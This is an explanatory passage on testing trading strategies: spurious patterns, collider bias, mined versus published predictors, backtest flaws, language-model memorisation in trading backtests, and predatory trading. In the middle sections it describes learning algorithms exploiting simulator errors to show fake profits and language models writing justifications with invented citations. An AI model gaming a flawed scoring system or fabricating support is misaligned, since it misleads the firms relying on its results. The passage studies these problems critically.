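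Other evidence is more useful than another decade of returns. If clever tickers work because people remember them, more people should trade those shares, and the effect should be weaker for companies that everyone knows. Prices should also respond when a company changes only its ticker. Baer and colleagues cite research on some of these points: shares whose tickers are English words are easier to trade, and prices usually fall after a ticker change. These findings support the idea that tickers influence investors, but they don't establish that clever tickers beat the market. There are no comparable predictions to test for the rule that buys shares with S as the third letter of their ticker and shorts those with U.

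### What happens once algorithms trade on the pattern

Suppose a company adopts a fashionable new name, and investors would respond by pushing its share price from £10 to £12 over ten days. An algorithm that reads the announcement and buys at £10 can make £2 a share. As competitors install faster versions, the price reaches £12 within seconds and anyone slower earns nothing. The profit has gone, but the share is still overpriced, and it became overpriced ten days earlier. To correct the price, someone has to short the share, which is expensive or impossible with the shares of many small companies and risky while the fashion lasts.

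The algorithms' purchases also become training data for later models. A model trained on this data will learn that prices jump after a renaming, but the data does not show whether human investors or earlier algorithms caused the jump. If the humans lose interest, the algorithms may keep buying with only one another to sell to.

Companies adapt as well. Brooks reports in *The Right Ticker Symbol Can Mean Bigger Stock Returns* that 480 US companies changed their ticker symbols between 2005 and 2008, and that the number of symbols resembling the company's name rose by 63%. A couple of chief executives said they wanted to be more visible to investors. Fortune (2021) found similar competition among providers of exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's. One provider said that firms, including his own, increasingly wanted memorable tickers as more small investors entered the market.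 A clever ticker may have been nearly accidental when few companies thought about their symbols. Once companies choose tickers to attract buyers, a clever one also indicates that management wants attention, so returns from the earlier period are a poor guide to how such shares will perform.

### The case for stating a reason first

Arnott and colleagues, who found the ticker-letter rule, ask researchers to establish an economic rationale before looking at the data. They are wary of later explanations because a researcher who had found the opposite pattern could easily have explained that one too.

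Some arithmetic shows how much a prior reason can contribute. Let s be the share of candidate strategies that are real, w the chance that a real one passes a test, and f the chance that a worthless one passes. Then the probability that a strategy that passed is real is

P(real | passed) = s w / (s w + f (1 − s))

Suppose a test passes 80% of real strategies and 5% of spurious ones. If one candidate in five is real, a strategy that passes has an 80% chance of being real. If one in a thousand is real, the chance is 1.6%, even though the two strategies may have identical backtests. Requiring a reason before testing helps if strategies that people can justify are more likely to be real. It also limits the number of tests, at least when humans have to think of the reasons.

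In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), Marcos López de Prado, who helped devise the deflated Sharpe ratio, argues that a plausible story is not enough. He wants researchers to state which variables cause which and to test that structure, because otherwise a regression can give the wrong answer however much data it uses. The error often comes from the control variables, which a researcher holds constant to compare like with like.

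Suppose 100 companies start the year with strong accounts and 100 with weak ones. During the year, each company's share price rises or falls by 10%.

| Accounts | Shares that rose | Shares that fell | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 40 | +2% |
| Weak | 40 | 60 | −2% |

Buying the strong companies and shorting the weak ones earns 4% before costs. Suppose an analyst controls for whether a company's credit rating improved during the year, and rating agencies upgrade every company that has strong accounts or a rising share price. All 100 strong companies get an upgrade, as do the 40 weak ones whose shares rose. Among upgraded companies, the strong ones returned 2% on average and the weak ones 10%. The remaining companies are all weak, so they provide no comparison, and a regression with this control estimates the effect of strong accounts at −8%. An analyst who trusted this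 estimate would buy weak companies, short strong ones and lose 4% a year.

Statisticians call the upgrade a collider, a variable that two others both cause. A weak company gets an upgrade only if its shares rise, so looking only at upgraded companies removes every weak company that did badly. Collecting more companies of the same kind would leave the estimate at −8%. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the quality of the fit either, because accounts alone explain 4% of the variation in returns, while accounts and upgrades together explain 52%. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to include upgrades. If the control had been a common cause of strong accounts and high returns, such as belonging to a booming industry, leaving it out would have been the mistake. The correlations may be the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know something about how companies,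 ratings and prices work to choose correctly.

A careful backtest would catch this error, since buying the weak companies in January would lose money and nobody knows in January which companies will get upgrades. The causal argument is strongest for firms that estimate a relationship by regression and then build a portfolio from the coefficients. Traders also don't always need a cause, because a signal that doesn't cause returns can still predict them as long as whatever connects the two stays in place. But a trader who doesn't know what the connection is has little warning when it breaks.

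### Renaissance Technologies

The best-known argument against requiring a reason for a pattern is the record of Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing year, according to figures from Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), cited in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). The firm hired mathematicians and computer scientists rather than economists, and used computers to search past prices for recurring patterns. Zuckerman reports that by 1997, its researchers could not fully explain more than half of the signals it was discovering.

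Renaissance appears to have been open-minded about where to look for patterns. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reports that Simons once investigated whether sunspots affect markets, though he would not reveal what he found. But one executive told Zuckerman that the firm would not trade on something nonsensical, such as shares doing well because their tickers began with A.

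The fund could do without explanations partly because it made so many trades. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right 50.75% of the time. If every trade wins or loses the same amount, the average gain is 1.5% of the amount at stake, and the t-statistic after n independent trades is about 0.015 × √n, which reaches 3 after 40,000 trades. A fund that makes 40,000 such trades a year has a Sharpe ratio of 3 and can gather strong evidence from one year of live trading. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 36 years to reach the same t-statistic. Medallion made millions of trades, but many of them must have overlapped, so the raw count overstates the evidence.

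Believers in efficient markets can also explain a record like this as luck. In *Wall Street Mysteries*, a review of Zuckerman's book, Kling compares successful speculators to the winners of a coin-flipping tournament with thousands of players. Even Medallion's 31 years without a loss are weaker evidence against luck than they seem. An investment with a 75% chance of rising each year, roughly the US stock market's record, has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of rising 31 times in a row, and there have been more than 7,500 funds. The size of Medallion's returns is much harder to attribute to luck. The economist Bradford Cornell, whose analysis Whyte describes, found no convincing explanation for them, either as a reward for risk or as the result of better trading.

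A more serious problem is that Medallion became famous because it succeeded. Other firms may have traded signals they couldn't explain, closed after a bad year, and received little attention. The fund shows that unexplained signals can make a skilled firm a great deal of money, but not how often they do.

A group of signals can also have an explanation that the individual signals lack. Kling suggests that Medallion may have earned its profits by supplying liquidity. When a mutual fund buys a large number of a company's shares, it temporarily pushes up the price, and a short-term trader who recognises the pattern can sell to it and buy back after the price drops. This explanation can be checked against more than the fund's profits, because it implies that opportunities should be limited in size and fade over longer holding periods. Medallion did stay at about $10 billion by paying out its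 profits, and it gained 76% in 2018, when two other Renaissance funds that accepted outside money and followed a different strategy gained 8.5% and 3.2%, according to Whyte. These facts are consistent with Kling's suggestion but don't prove it.

### Computer searches against published research

Medallion is only one fund, but *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested the value of reasons across the academic literature. The researchers compared each of 173 published predictors of share returns with strategies that a computer had found by trying 29,315 ratios of accounting items. The computer kept every strategy with a t-statistic above 2 over the years the published study covered, which left roughly 6,000 to compare with each predictor. The researchers then scaled all the strategies to an average return of 1% a month in those years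 and measured what they earned afterwards.

The published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ratios kept 51%. On that scale, all the work behind the published research, including the theory and the refereeing, added 0.02 percentage points a month. Book-to-market, a well-known predictor that compares a company's accounting value with its market value, did slightly worse after its original sample than 171 mined ratios with similar records. Momentum, the strategy of buying shares that have recently risen, did better than its mined counterparts.

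Detailed theory did not help either. Economists often explain a predictor's return as compensation for risk, which ought to make it last, because investors will keep demanding payment for bearing the risk. The 34 of the 173 predictors that had this explanation lost 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the others. With so few of them, that difference may be chance, but the fall itself is clear. One predictor, based on companies' property holdings, was supported by a detailed mathematical model that matched the US economy, yet it earned 0.01% a month from 2005 to 2022.

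When Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on 3,160 portfolios built from the letters of ticker symbols, the strategies it selected earned about nothing afterwards. The number of accounting ratios that passed helps explain why the computer did better with them. If all 29,315 had been worthless, about 1,300 would have passed by luck. About 6,000 passed, so luck can account for little more than a fifth of them on average. Accounting items describe a company's business, and accountants chose to record them because they matter to its owners and lenders, so someone who searches them already has a weak reason to expect a real pattern. That weak reason seems to provide most of the benefit, and adding a full theory gained little.

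This result seems to conflict with the high rate of false discoveries that Chordia and colleagues estimated for machine-made strategies. Part of the difference is that Chordia and colleagues tested whether a strategy earned more than six known factors could explain, whereas Chen and colleagues counted the whole return. A search can rediscover a real pattern that investors already know. When the computer used only data from 1963 to 1980, its strongest signals included growth in assets and inventories and new share issues, all of which academics described years later. But ratios that had little correlation with published predictors also kept much of their return, so rediscovery explains only part of the result.

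A firm should be careful about relying on these averages, because they do not subtract trading costs. In a related test, the decline was much steeper when larger companies counted for more in each portfolio, as they would for a fund with a lot of money to invest. The 51% is also an average over thousands of ratios, so a firm that trades only the ratio with the best backtest cannot count on getting that result.

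### Reasons written to order

One explanation Chen and colleagues offer for theory's poor performance is that a talented theorist can justify almost any pattern. Language models have since made such justifications easy to produce. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), Novy-Marx and Velikov mined more than 30,000 signals from accounting data and kept the 96 that passed a demanding series of statistical tests. They then had language models write three complete papers about each signal. Each paper gave a different theoretical justification for the signal, with citations to earlier research, some of which did not exist. Novy-Marx and Velikov presented the exercise partly as a warning about hypothesising after the results are known, which computers can now do on an industrial scale.

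A reason is evidence only to the extent that real patterns are easier to explain than worthless ones. Suppose an analyst can find a convincing reason for 60% of real patterns and 10% of worthless ones. If the analyst explains a pattern, the probability that it is real rises from 50% to about 86%. If a language model can write a convincing reason for every pattern, its explanation leaves the probability at 50%. The explanation may even make matters worse, because a manager who reads a fluent one will probably put more money into the strategy.

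Requiring the reason before the backtest does not fully solve this. A firm can have a model write 30,000 rationales, test all the strategies, and keep those that made money, each with a rationale that predates its test. The firm has then followed the rule of Arnott and colleagues but run the same search as before. The rule worked partly because human researchers found it slow and tiring to think of reasons.

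### What a reason has to predict

A reason helps check a pattern when it implies a prediction that could turn out false and that the backtest did not measure. Rashes explained the link between MCI, a fund, and MCIC, a telephone company, by suggesting that investors confused the two tickers. If so, the fund's trading volume should have jumped on days with important news about the telephone company, and the link should have ended once MCI Communications merged with WorldCom in 1998 and its ticker disappeared. An analyst could check both predictions without knowing whether anyone had made money. When a model writes the rationale, the firm should ask for such predictions before the model has access to the relevant data, and count how many fail. A model can easily write three incompatible explanations, but their predictions about trading volume or about who is buying cannot all be right.

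It should also specify when to stop trading. Simons told Teitelbaum that the laws of financial markets, unlike those of physics, change over time, and a strategy's failure can take years to show in its profits. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S stops working altogether, the shortfall takes about (2/S)² years to reach two standard errors, which is four years for a ratio of 1 and sixteen for a ratio of 0.5. For the fast trading in the Medallion example, with a ratio of 3, it takes about five months, so a firm of that kind can rely much more on its results.

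The dot-com name changes show how a stopping condition can help a slower trader. An algorithm that had learned from 1998 and 1999 data to buy companies that adopted internet names could not have learned from that data that the pattern would end. A trader who attributed the gains to investors' enthusiasm for the internet would have known to watch that enthusiasm and had grounds to stop when internet shares collapsed in 2000. The same explanation also suggests the later pattern, in which investors rewarded companies for dropping internet names.

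A harmful strategy can still have a good explanation for its profits. The trader who spread a false takeover story could explain exactly why his trade made money, who would buy from him and when the price would fall back, and all of his predictions might come true. But a manager who read his explanation could see the fraud in it, whereas the trading record contains only a purchase at £10 and a sale at £12.

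## Profits that exist only in the test

Correcting for luck does not fix a backtest that calculates profit wrongly. If the data contain tomorrow's news, or the simulator fills orders at prices nobody offered, a strategy that exploits the error will show steady profits, even on held-out data, because the same error affects those data. Its Sharpe ratio may be 10 or more, and the deflated Sharpe ratio will then indicate that the strategy is almost certainly real. A search for the highest profit is also likely to find such errors before real patterns, because real patterns in a competitive market yield small, unreliable profits.

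### Information from the future

Look-ahead bias arises when a backtest gives a strategy information that nobody had at the time of the trade. A common cause is matching news to prices by date. The New York market closes at 16:00. If a company announces good results at 16:05, and the data list the headline and the closing price under the same date, the algorithm trains on good news paired with a price that does not yet reflect it. It learns to buy at the close and sell a day later, after the price has jumped. A live trader who reads the headline at 16:05 has missed the close, and the price has usually moved by the time the market opens the next morning.

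Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect on large US shares between January and November 2026. The rule was to buy a company's shares for one day after a headline reported that it had beaten forecasts or raised its outlook, and to short them after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points a trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When Wang released each headline at its minute of publication and filled orders at the next opening, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points a trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trading on them earned 103.0 basis points a trade in the flawed test and lost 8.3 in the corrected one.

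Other leaks are harder to see. A company's accounts for the year to December usually appear weeks later, and statistical offices revise figures such as economic growth long after first publishing them. A database that stores only the final figures, dated by the period they describe, gives the learner numbers that no trader had at the time.

A firm can check for leaks without knowing where they are. Wang replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether the strategy's inputs up to that day have changed. If they have, future data were reaching the strategy. A leak that lasts a single evening shows up only if the strategy makes a decision on the chosen day. Wang planted 48 leaks, and the check caught them all when it used decision days. With days fixed in advance, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

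### Companies missing from the data

Survivorship bias comes from data that leave out companies that failed. Suppose the shares of 20 companies fall from £10 to £5. Ten of the companies then go bankrupt, and the shares of the other ten recover to £10. Someone who bought one share in each at £5 would gain £50 on the recoveries, lose £50 on the bankruptcies and break even. If the database has dropped the bankrupt companies, it contains only the ten shares that halved and then doubled. The learner learns to buy as much as it can of any share that halves, because this trade has never lost money in its data. In live trading, it also buys shares in companies that are about to fail, because they look the same as the ones about to recover.

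Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, cite estimates that survivorship bias distorts annual returns by between 0.1% and 0.9%. These are averages over many investments. A learning algorithm selects the trades with the highest measured profit, which may be the ones most distorted by the failures missing from the data, so the error in its measured returns can be much larger.

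Testing on today's largest companies has a similar effect even if the database is complete. An equal investment in each of the 56 large companies in Wang's test would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2026, the same companies returned 11.4% and the fund returned 12.1%. Some of the gap in 2020 may reflect the mix of industries on the list, but nobody choosing shares in January 2020 knew which companies would still be large six years later.

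Li, Kim and colleagues also retested two trading systems built on language models, FinMem and FinAgent, whose original tests had covered six months and five or six shares. FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla. The retest, using the language model GPT-4o, gave 0.40. Li, Kim and colleagues then tested both systems on shares drawn at random from past lists of the S&P 500's members between 2004 and 2024, including companies that had since left the market. Simply holding the shares gave an average ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The wider test changed the years as well as the companies, so it can't show how much of the original result came from survivorship.

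### Prices that nobody offered

Suppose the highest waiting order to buy a share is at £99.95 and the lowest waiting order to sell is at £100.05. Traders who want to sell immediately receive £99.95, and traders who want to buy immediately pay £100.05. If these sellers and buyers take turns, the last traded price alternates between £99.95 and £100.05, although the share's value hasn't changed.

A simple simulator fills every order at the last traded price. If trades alternate between £99.95 and £100.05, the learner can profit in the simulator by buying after a trade at the lower price and selling after a trade at the higher one. In the market, its orders would trade against the waiting orders, so it would buy at £100.05 and sell at £99.95, making a loss.

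| | Buys at | Sells at | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | £99.95 | £100.05 | +£0.10 |
| Real market | £100.05 | £99.95 | −£0.10 |

If the learner trades 1,000 shares in this way 500 times a day, the simulator reports a profit of £50,000 a day where a real trader would lose £50,000. The simulator is wrong by 10p on the purchase and another 10p on the sale, so the measurement gap is 20p a share. Every trade adds to the score, so the learner will trade as often as the simulator allows.

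Deducting a fee may not be enough. A fee of 2p a share on each order still leaves a simulated profit of 6p. A fee of 5p, half the gap between the two prices, reduces the profit to zero, but the true result is a loss of 10p. The 5p fee gives the right answer if the simulator starts from the midpoint of £100 instead of the last traded price.

A patient trader can place a limit order to buy at £99.95 and wait, which is how market makers earn the gap. Simulators can overstate the profit from these orders too. Suppose the price touches £99.95 ten times. Eight times it returns to £100.05, and twice it keeps falling and the trader has to sell at £99.85. A simulator that fills the order at every touch reports gains of 80p and losses of 20p, for a profit of 60p. In a real market, the order waits behind earlier orders at the same price. It might fill on only one of the eight touches that end well,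 because few sellers arrive, but on both of the falls, because sellers use up the whole queue. The trader then gains 10p and loses 20p, for a net loss of 10p.

### A market that does not react

A simulator that replays recorded prices will often let an algorithm buy a million shares at the same price as a hundred. Suppose the algorithm finds a pattern that predicts a 0.1% rise. In the simulator, it gains £10 on £10,000 of shares and £100,000 on £100 million, so it increases its orders up to whatever limit the designer has set. In live trading, if price impact raises the average price paid for £100 million of shares by 0.3%, the trade loses about £200,000 before the cost of selling.

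Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained five reinforcement learning algorithms on Nasdaq 100 shares. They compared a flat trading cost of 10 basis points with a cost that rises with the size of an order relative to the share's trading volume. Under the flat cost, one algorithm with default settings replaced 19% of its portfolio a day and paid $200,000 a day in trading costs. Under the rising cost, it replaced 1% a day and paid $8,000. Its total return in the test period fell only from 22% to 18%, so most of the trading had added little.

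Modelling price impact did not always lower returns. After Abbade and Costa tuned the settings, one algorithm's return fell from 34% to 25% when they switched from the flat cost to the rising one, but another's rose from 24% to 30%. The switch changes both the cost of each trade and what the algorithm learns to do, so these figures don't measure how much the flat cost overstated profits. They also come from a single test period.

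Recorded data limit how realistic a simulator can be. As *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains, a designer can tell from a recorded order book which waiting orders a large purchase would have used up. But the record can't show how other traders would have changed their orders in response, and many studies leave out that response or ignore price impact altogether. In a replay, the price also has to return to its recorded path after each of the learner's trades, according to *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so the simulator can include only impact that fades.

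Both studies instead simulate a market of artificial traders who react to the learner's trades. But these traders follow rules that a designer made up, so the learner may profit from quirks that no real trader shares.

### Language models that have read the answers

A backtest can leak future information to a language model that is trading, even if it releases every headline at the right minute. The model's training text runs up to a date called the training cutoff. For events before that date, the model may have been trained on both a company's announcement and later reports of how its shares moved.

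In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's closing level on each trading day since 1990, giving it no other information. They also showed it a day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal and asked for the date. Wang asked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods, and compared its answers with the actual moves.

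| Test of memory | Source | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the S&P 500's level | Lopez-Lira and colleagues | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Days on which the stated level moved in the right direction | Lopez-Lira and colleagues | 81% | 46% |
| Headlines dated to the right month and year | Lopez-Lira and colleagues | 90% | 21% |
| Rank correlation between recalled and actual share moves | Wang | 0.69 | 0.25 |

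The direction of the index matters most to a trader. If the index moves by 0.7% on a typical day, someone who predicts the direction correctly on 81% of days gains about 0.43% a day before costs, enough to nearly triple an account in a year. GPT-4o also remembers share prices better for large companies than for small ones. Over roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth. A model will therefore tend to look most skilful on famous shares, which developers of trading systems often choose for their tests.

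Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a model's forecasts for dates before its training cutoff cannot show how well it forecasts. A correct forecast may come from analysis or from memory, and a wrong one does not rule out memory, because the model may be imitating what a forecaster of the time would have written.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for whether memory contributes to a set of forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. Their measure of memory, M, is the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded up about 318% the next day. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model gave "up"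 a probability of about 0.9999.

They then asked the model for a separate forecast, F, based on each day's headlines, and estimated

return = a + bF + cM + d(F × M)

The estimate of d was positive, meaning the forecasts worked better where the model remembered more, which points to memory. A one-step increase in F predicted a return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day, and a one-standard-deviation increase in M added 0.067 points to that effect, about a third. M fell to almost zero after the model's cutoff in December 2023, and d was no longer significant in 2024.

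Estimates of how much a model's memory adds to its trading profits vary widely. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five trading systems on GPT-4o in the middle six months of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024, after the model's cutoff. The market rose by 13 to 14% in both periods, but the systems' total returns fell by 50% to 72%, and their Sharpe ratios by 51% to 62%. *Profit Mirage* describes this as a collapse to "a statistical zero", although a 50% fall leaves half the return. Two six-month periods are also limited evidence. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) uses a similar comparison, and either test would also show a drop if the later market suited the strategy less.

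In a second test, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered the news, prices and other inputs. 82% of FinMem's predictions stayed the same, which they took as a sign of memorization. But an agent can ignore its inputs for other reasons. Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, or replaced them with another company's headlines, and the agents earned as much as before.

The comparison is cleaner when developers control a model's training text. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate versions of a model on text up to different dates. A strategy based on the model's interpretation of the news had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 when the model was trained without later text, and 3.65 when it was trained with it. That 14% increase is far smaller than the drops in *Profit Mirage*, though a commercial model trained on much more text may memorize more.

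A model's memory of the test period makes a good backtest hard to believe, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. GPT-4o had probably read about most of the two decades covered by the long test by Li, Kim and colleagues, yet the systems built on it still did worse than holding the shares.

### Masking, waiting and live trials

Instructing a model to disregard what it has memorized has little effect. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use any knowledge from the day in question or later, its average error in estimating the S&P 500's level rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

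Masking hides names, dates and other identifying details, but a model can often restore them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It named the right company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of calls by small ones. It did much worse with single headlines, naming the right company 7.5% of the time for the largest tenth of companies, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. A failed guess doesn't prove that masking worked, since the model may still recognise the industry or the state of the economy. Masking can also remove facts that a trader would legitimately use. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese shares, reports that masking changes how models trade as well as how much they earn.

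Testing a model only on data from after its cutoff avoids the problem, if the cutoff is known. *LiveOption* (2026) tested eight models on option trading with data from 2025. Four had no published cutoff, and a fifth had a cutoff of January 2026, after the test period had ended. The period after a cutoff is also short, and it starts again with each new model. Suppose a model predicts the market's direction correctly on 60% of days before its cutoff, only because it has memorized past data, and on 50% of days afterwards. With 60 days of new data, a standard statistical test would miss the drop about two times in three.

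Live trials go further, because future prices can't leak into the test. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) has language models trade on prices and news as they arrive, and its test lasted 50 days. Over 50 days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.2, so a model would need a measured ratio of about 4.5 to be two standard errors above zero. A model with a true ratio of 1 has about a one in three chance of doing worse than cash. If eight models with no skill traded independently, the best would on average show a ratio above 3.

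*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a two-month live trial and concludes that its agents demonstrated "genuine reasoning ability". Profits over two months cannot support that conclusion, because the standard error is about 2.4. The models also add randomness, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Researchers can average this out in a backtest by repeating a run many times, but they cannot repeat the days of a live trial.

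Wang's own benchmark uses timed headlines, masked and unmasked runs, and several seeds. In 91 runs of six models, none earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles explained. The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, and they could only buy shares in large US companies, once a week. Stronger models with more freedom might do better.

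Short live trials are much better at exposing unrealistic trade prices in a simulator than at measuring skill. The learner whose simulator let it buy at £99.95 and sell at £100.05 would lose money on its first live trade, and the firm could find out why by comparing each price it paid with the simulated price. A few hundred small orders are enough for this if they are real, because a contest that combines live prices with simulated orders can repeat the same mistake. These small orders will not show how far the price would move if the firm traded a thousand times as much.

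## Trading ahead of events and the reversals that follow

Anticipatory trading means buying or selling before an expected event or another trader's expected order. An algorithm can make money this way in live trading by correctly predicting a price rise, even if its estimate of the asset's value is wrong. Good news and large buy orders both raise prices. After news, the price usually stays near its new level, but after a large order, much of the change may reverse. If the firm scores the algorithm before the reversal, buying ahead of the order looks as good as buying ahead of the news.

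### Temporary and permanent price changes

Suppose a drug company's shares trade at £100, and a successful trial raises their value to £110. Anyone who bought the day before gains £10 a share and can expect to keep it. Now suppose there is no trial, but a pension fund buys a million shares to invest new contributions. Its orders push the price up, and once it stops buying, the price drifts back towards £100. The people who sold to the fund earn the difference in return for supplying shares at short notice.

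Most large orders have both effects, because other traders do not know why someone is buying. If they suspect the buyer has good information, they raise their estimates of the company's value, and that part of the price change lasts.

In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, the Bank of England policymaker Hall (2024) distinguishes value traders, who look for information that an asset's price does not yet reflect, from flow-analysis traders, who study supply and demand. When an asset is cheap, a value trader buys it, but a flow-analysis trader who expects other people to keep selling will sell it, which lowers the price further. Hall acknowledges that real traders mix the two styles. A profit objective rewards whichever style makes more money at the time.

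A trade's legality does not depend on whether the price later reverses. A broker who buys ahead of a client's order is front-running, which is generally illegal, but a trader who infers the same order from public data and buys ahead of it generally breaks no rule. Similarly, one investor may buy before a merger after careful research and another after a tip from an insider, and the price change lasts in both cases. A firm that searched its records for reversals would therefore catch some trading ahead of orders but no insider trading.

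### How a short scoring window rewards a loss

A fund wants to buy 1,000,000 shares with a fair value of £100 each. Every 500,000 shares bought raises the price by £1, and the whole increase is temporary. If no one else trades, the fund pushes the price from £100 to £102 and pays £101 per share on average.

A trading algorithm predicts the order and buys 200,000 shares first. This raises the price to £100.40, so the algorithm pays £100.20 on average. If it then sells steadily while the fund buys, the price rises from £100.40 to £102, and both trade at an average of £101.20. The algorithm gains £1 a share, or £200,000. The fund pays 20p more for each of its million shares, also £200,000 in total. The algorithm has added nothing to the supply of shares, since it bought from sellers the fund would have bought from anyway.

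If the algorithm keeps its shares until the fund finishes buying, the price reaches £102.40. Selling them then would push the price back to £102, so the algorithm would receive an average of £102.20 per share and gain £400,000. The fund has paid £101.40 per share on average, so its extra cost again equals the algorithm's gain.

But suppose the firm scores the algorithm as soon as the fund finishes, and values any shares it still holds at the latest price. An algorithm that keeps its shares is then credited with a profit of £2.20 a share, or £440,000. Once the price is back at £100, the shares are worth 20p less than the algorithm paid, and the profit becomes a loss of £40,000.

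| What the algorithm does with its 200,000 shares | Score just after the fund finishes | Result once the price is back at £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sells while the fund buys | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Sells as soon as the fund finishes | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Holds | £440,000 | −£40,000 |

The early score ranks the only losing choice first. It even penalises selling at the top, because a sale pushes the price down, while the score values unsold shares at £102.40, even though the algorithm couldn't sell them all at that price. If the algorithm had instead bought before news that raised the fair value to £102.40, holding would have scored the same £440,000, and the gain would have lasted.

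Reinforcement learning can shorten the window without anyone setting a deadline. Designers commonly use a discount factor, which makes a reward count for slightly less with each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99 per minute, a fall of £480,000 that comes four hours and ten minutes later counts as about £39,000. Holding then scores about £401,000, slightly more than selling at the top. A model trained to predict prices ten minutes ahead has a similar limitation, because its training doesn't penalise it for missing a fall in the eleventh minute, which a longer window would include.

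### Forced sellers

An order is easiest to anticipate when the trader is forced to place it. A fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell at once if its lender demands more money, which is known as a margin call. In *Predatory Trading*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) analyse what other large traders do when they know that a fund must sell. In their model, each large trader can hold only a limited amount of an asset, and long-term investors will buy more of it only at a lower price.

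In one of their examples, two hedge funds each hold eight units. The price is 116 and falls by 1 for each unit they sell. One fund gets into difficulty and has to sell everything. If the other did nothing during the sale, the price would fall to 108, and the distressed fund would receive an average of 112 a unit, or 896 in total. The healthy fund can hold up to ten units, so it could then buy two more at an average of 109, for 218 in total, which would raise the price to 110.

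The healthy fund does better by selling its own eight units at the same time as the distressed fund. The price falls to 100, and each fund receives 864. The healthy fund then buys ten units at an average of 105, so it ends with the same ten units and the final price is again 110. Its net cost is 186 instead of 218, and the 32 it saves equals the distressed fund's loss.

The healthy fund maximises profit, so it keeps selling even when the price is below 110, the level to which it expects the price to return. It sells its last unit for 101 and can buy it back for 100.50. A fund that followed a rule of buying whatever is cheap would have stopped selling well before this point.

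More competition among predators makes this kind of trading less severe, because a predator that waits too long to buy back finds that others have already bought. In a second example, where a third of the large traders are in distress, Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas show the price falling 3.3 below its eventual level with two predators, 0.8 below with six and 0.3 below with eighteen. Even with an unlimited number of predators, the distressed traders receive less than they would in an orderly sale, because the price drops before they have sold most of their holdings.

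In this model the predator profits from the price impact of the distressed trader's sales. This differs from manipulation, in which a trader sets out to create the price move. The distinction is less clear when a rival is only close to a margin call, because the predator's own selling can push the price low enough to trigger the call, and the predator then profits from a crisis it helped to cause.

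Brunnermeier and Pedersen offer mostly anecdotal evidence for such behaviour. Business Week alleged that Goldman Sachs and others sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, while the fund was collapsing in 1998. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and without confidential information. Their model favours the predator by assuming that traders know exactly who is in distress and that long-term investors never try to profit from the price swing.

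An algorithm could learn the same behaviour without any concept of distress. It would only need data in which a certain pattern of falling prices and heavy selling tends to precede more selling and then a recovery. Selling during the fall and buying back afterwards would raise its score, whatever the other traders' reasons for selling.

### Shares that join an index

Changes to share indexes are a well-documented source of predictable orders. The S&P 500 is a list of about 500 large US companies, and funds that track it must buy the shares of any company that joins and sell those of any company that leaves. Since 1989, the index provider has usually announced changes several days before they take effect, so other traders can buy a joining company's shares first and sell them to the funds.

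The figures below come from Greenwood and Sammon's 2022 draft of *The Disappearing Index Effect*. They measured returns relative to the index, from the day before each announcement to the day after the change took effect.

| Period | Average return of companies added | Average return of companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.6% | −16.6% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | −12.3% |
| 2010–2020 | 0.8% | −0.6% |

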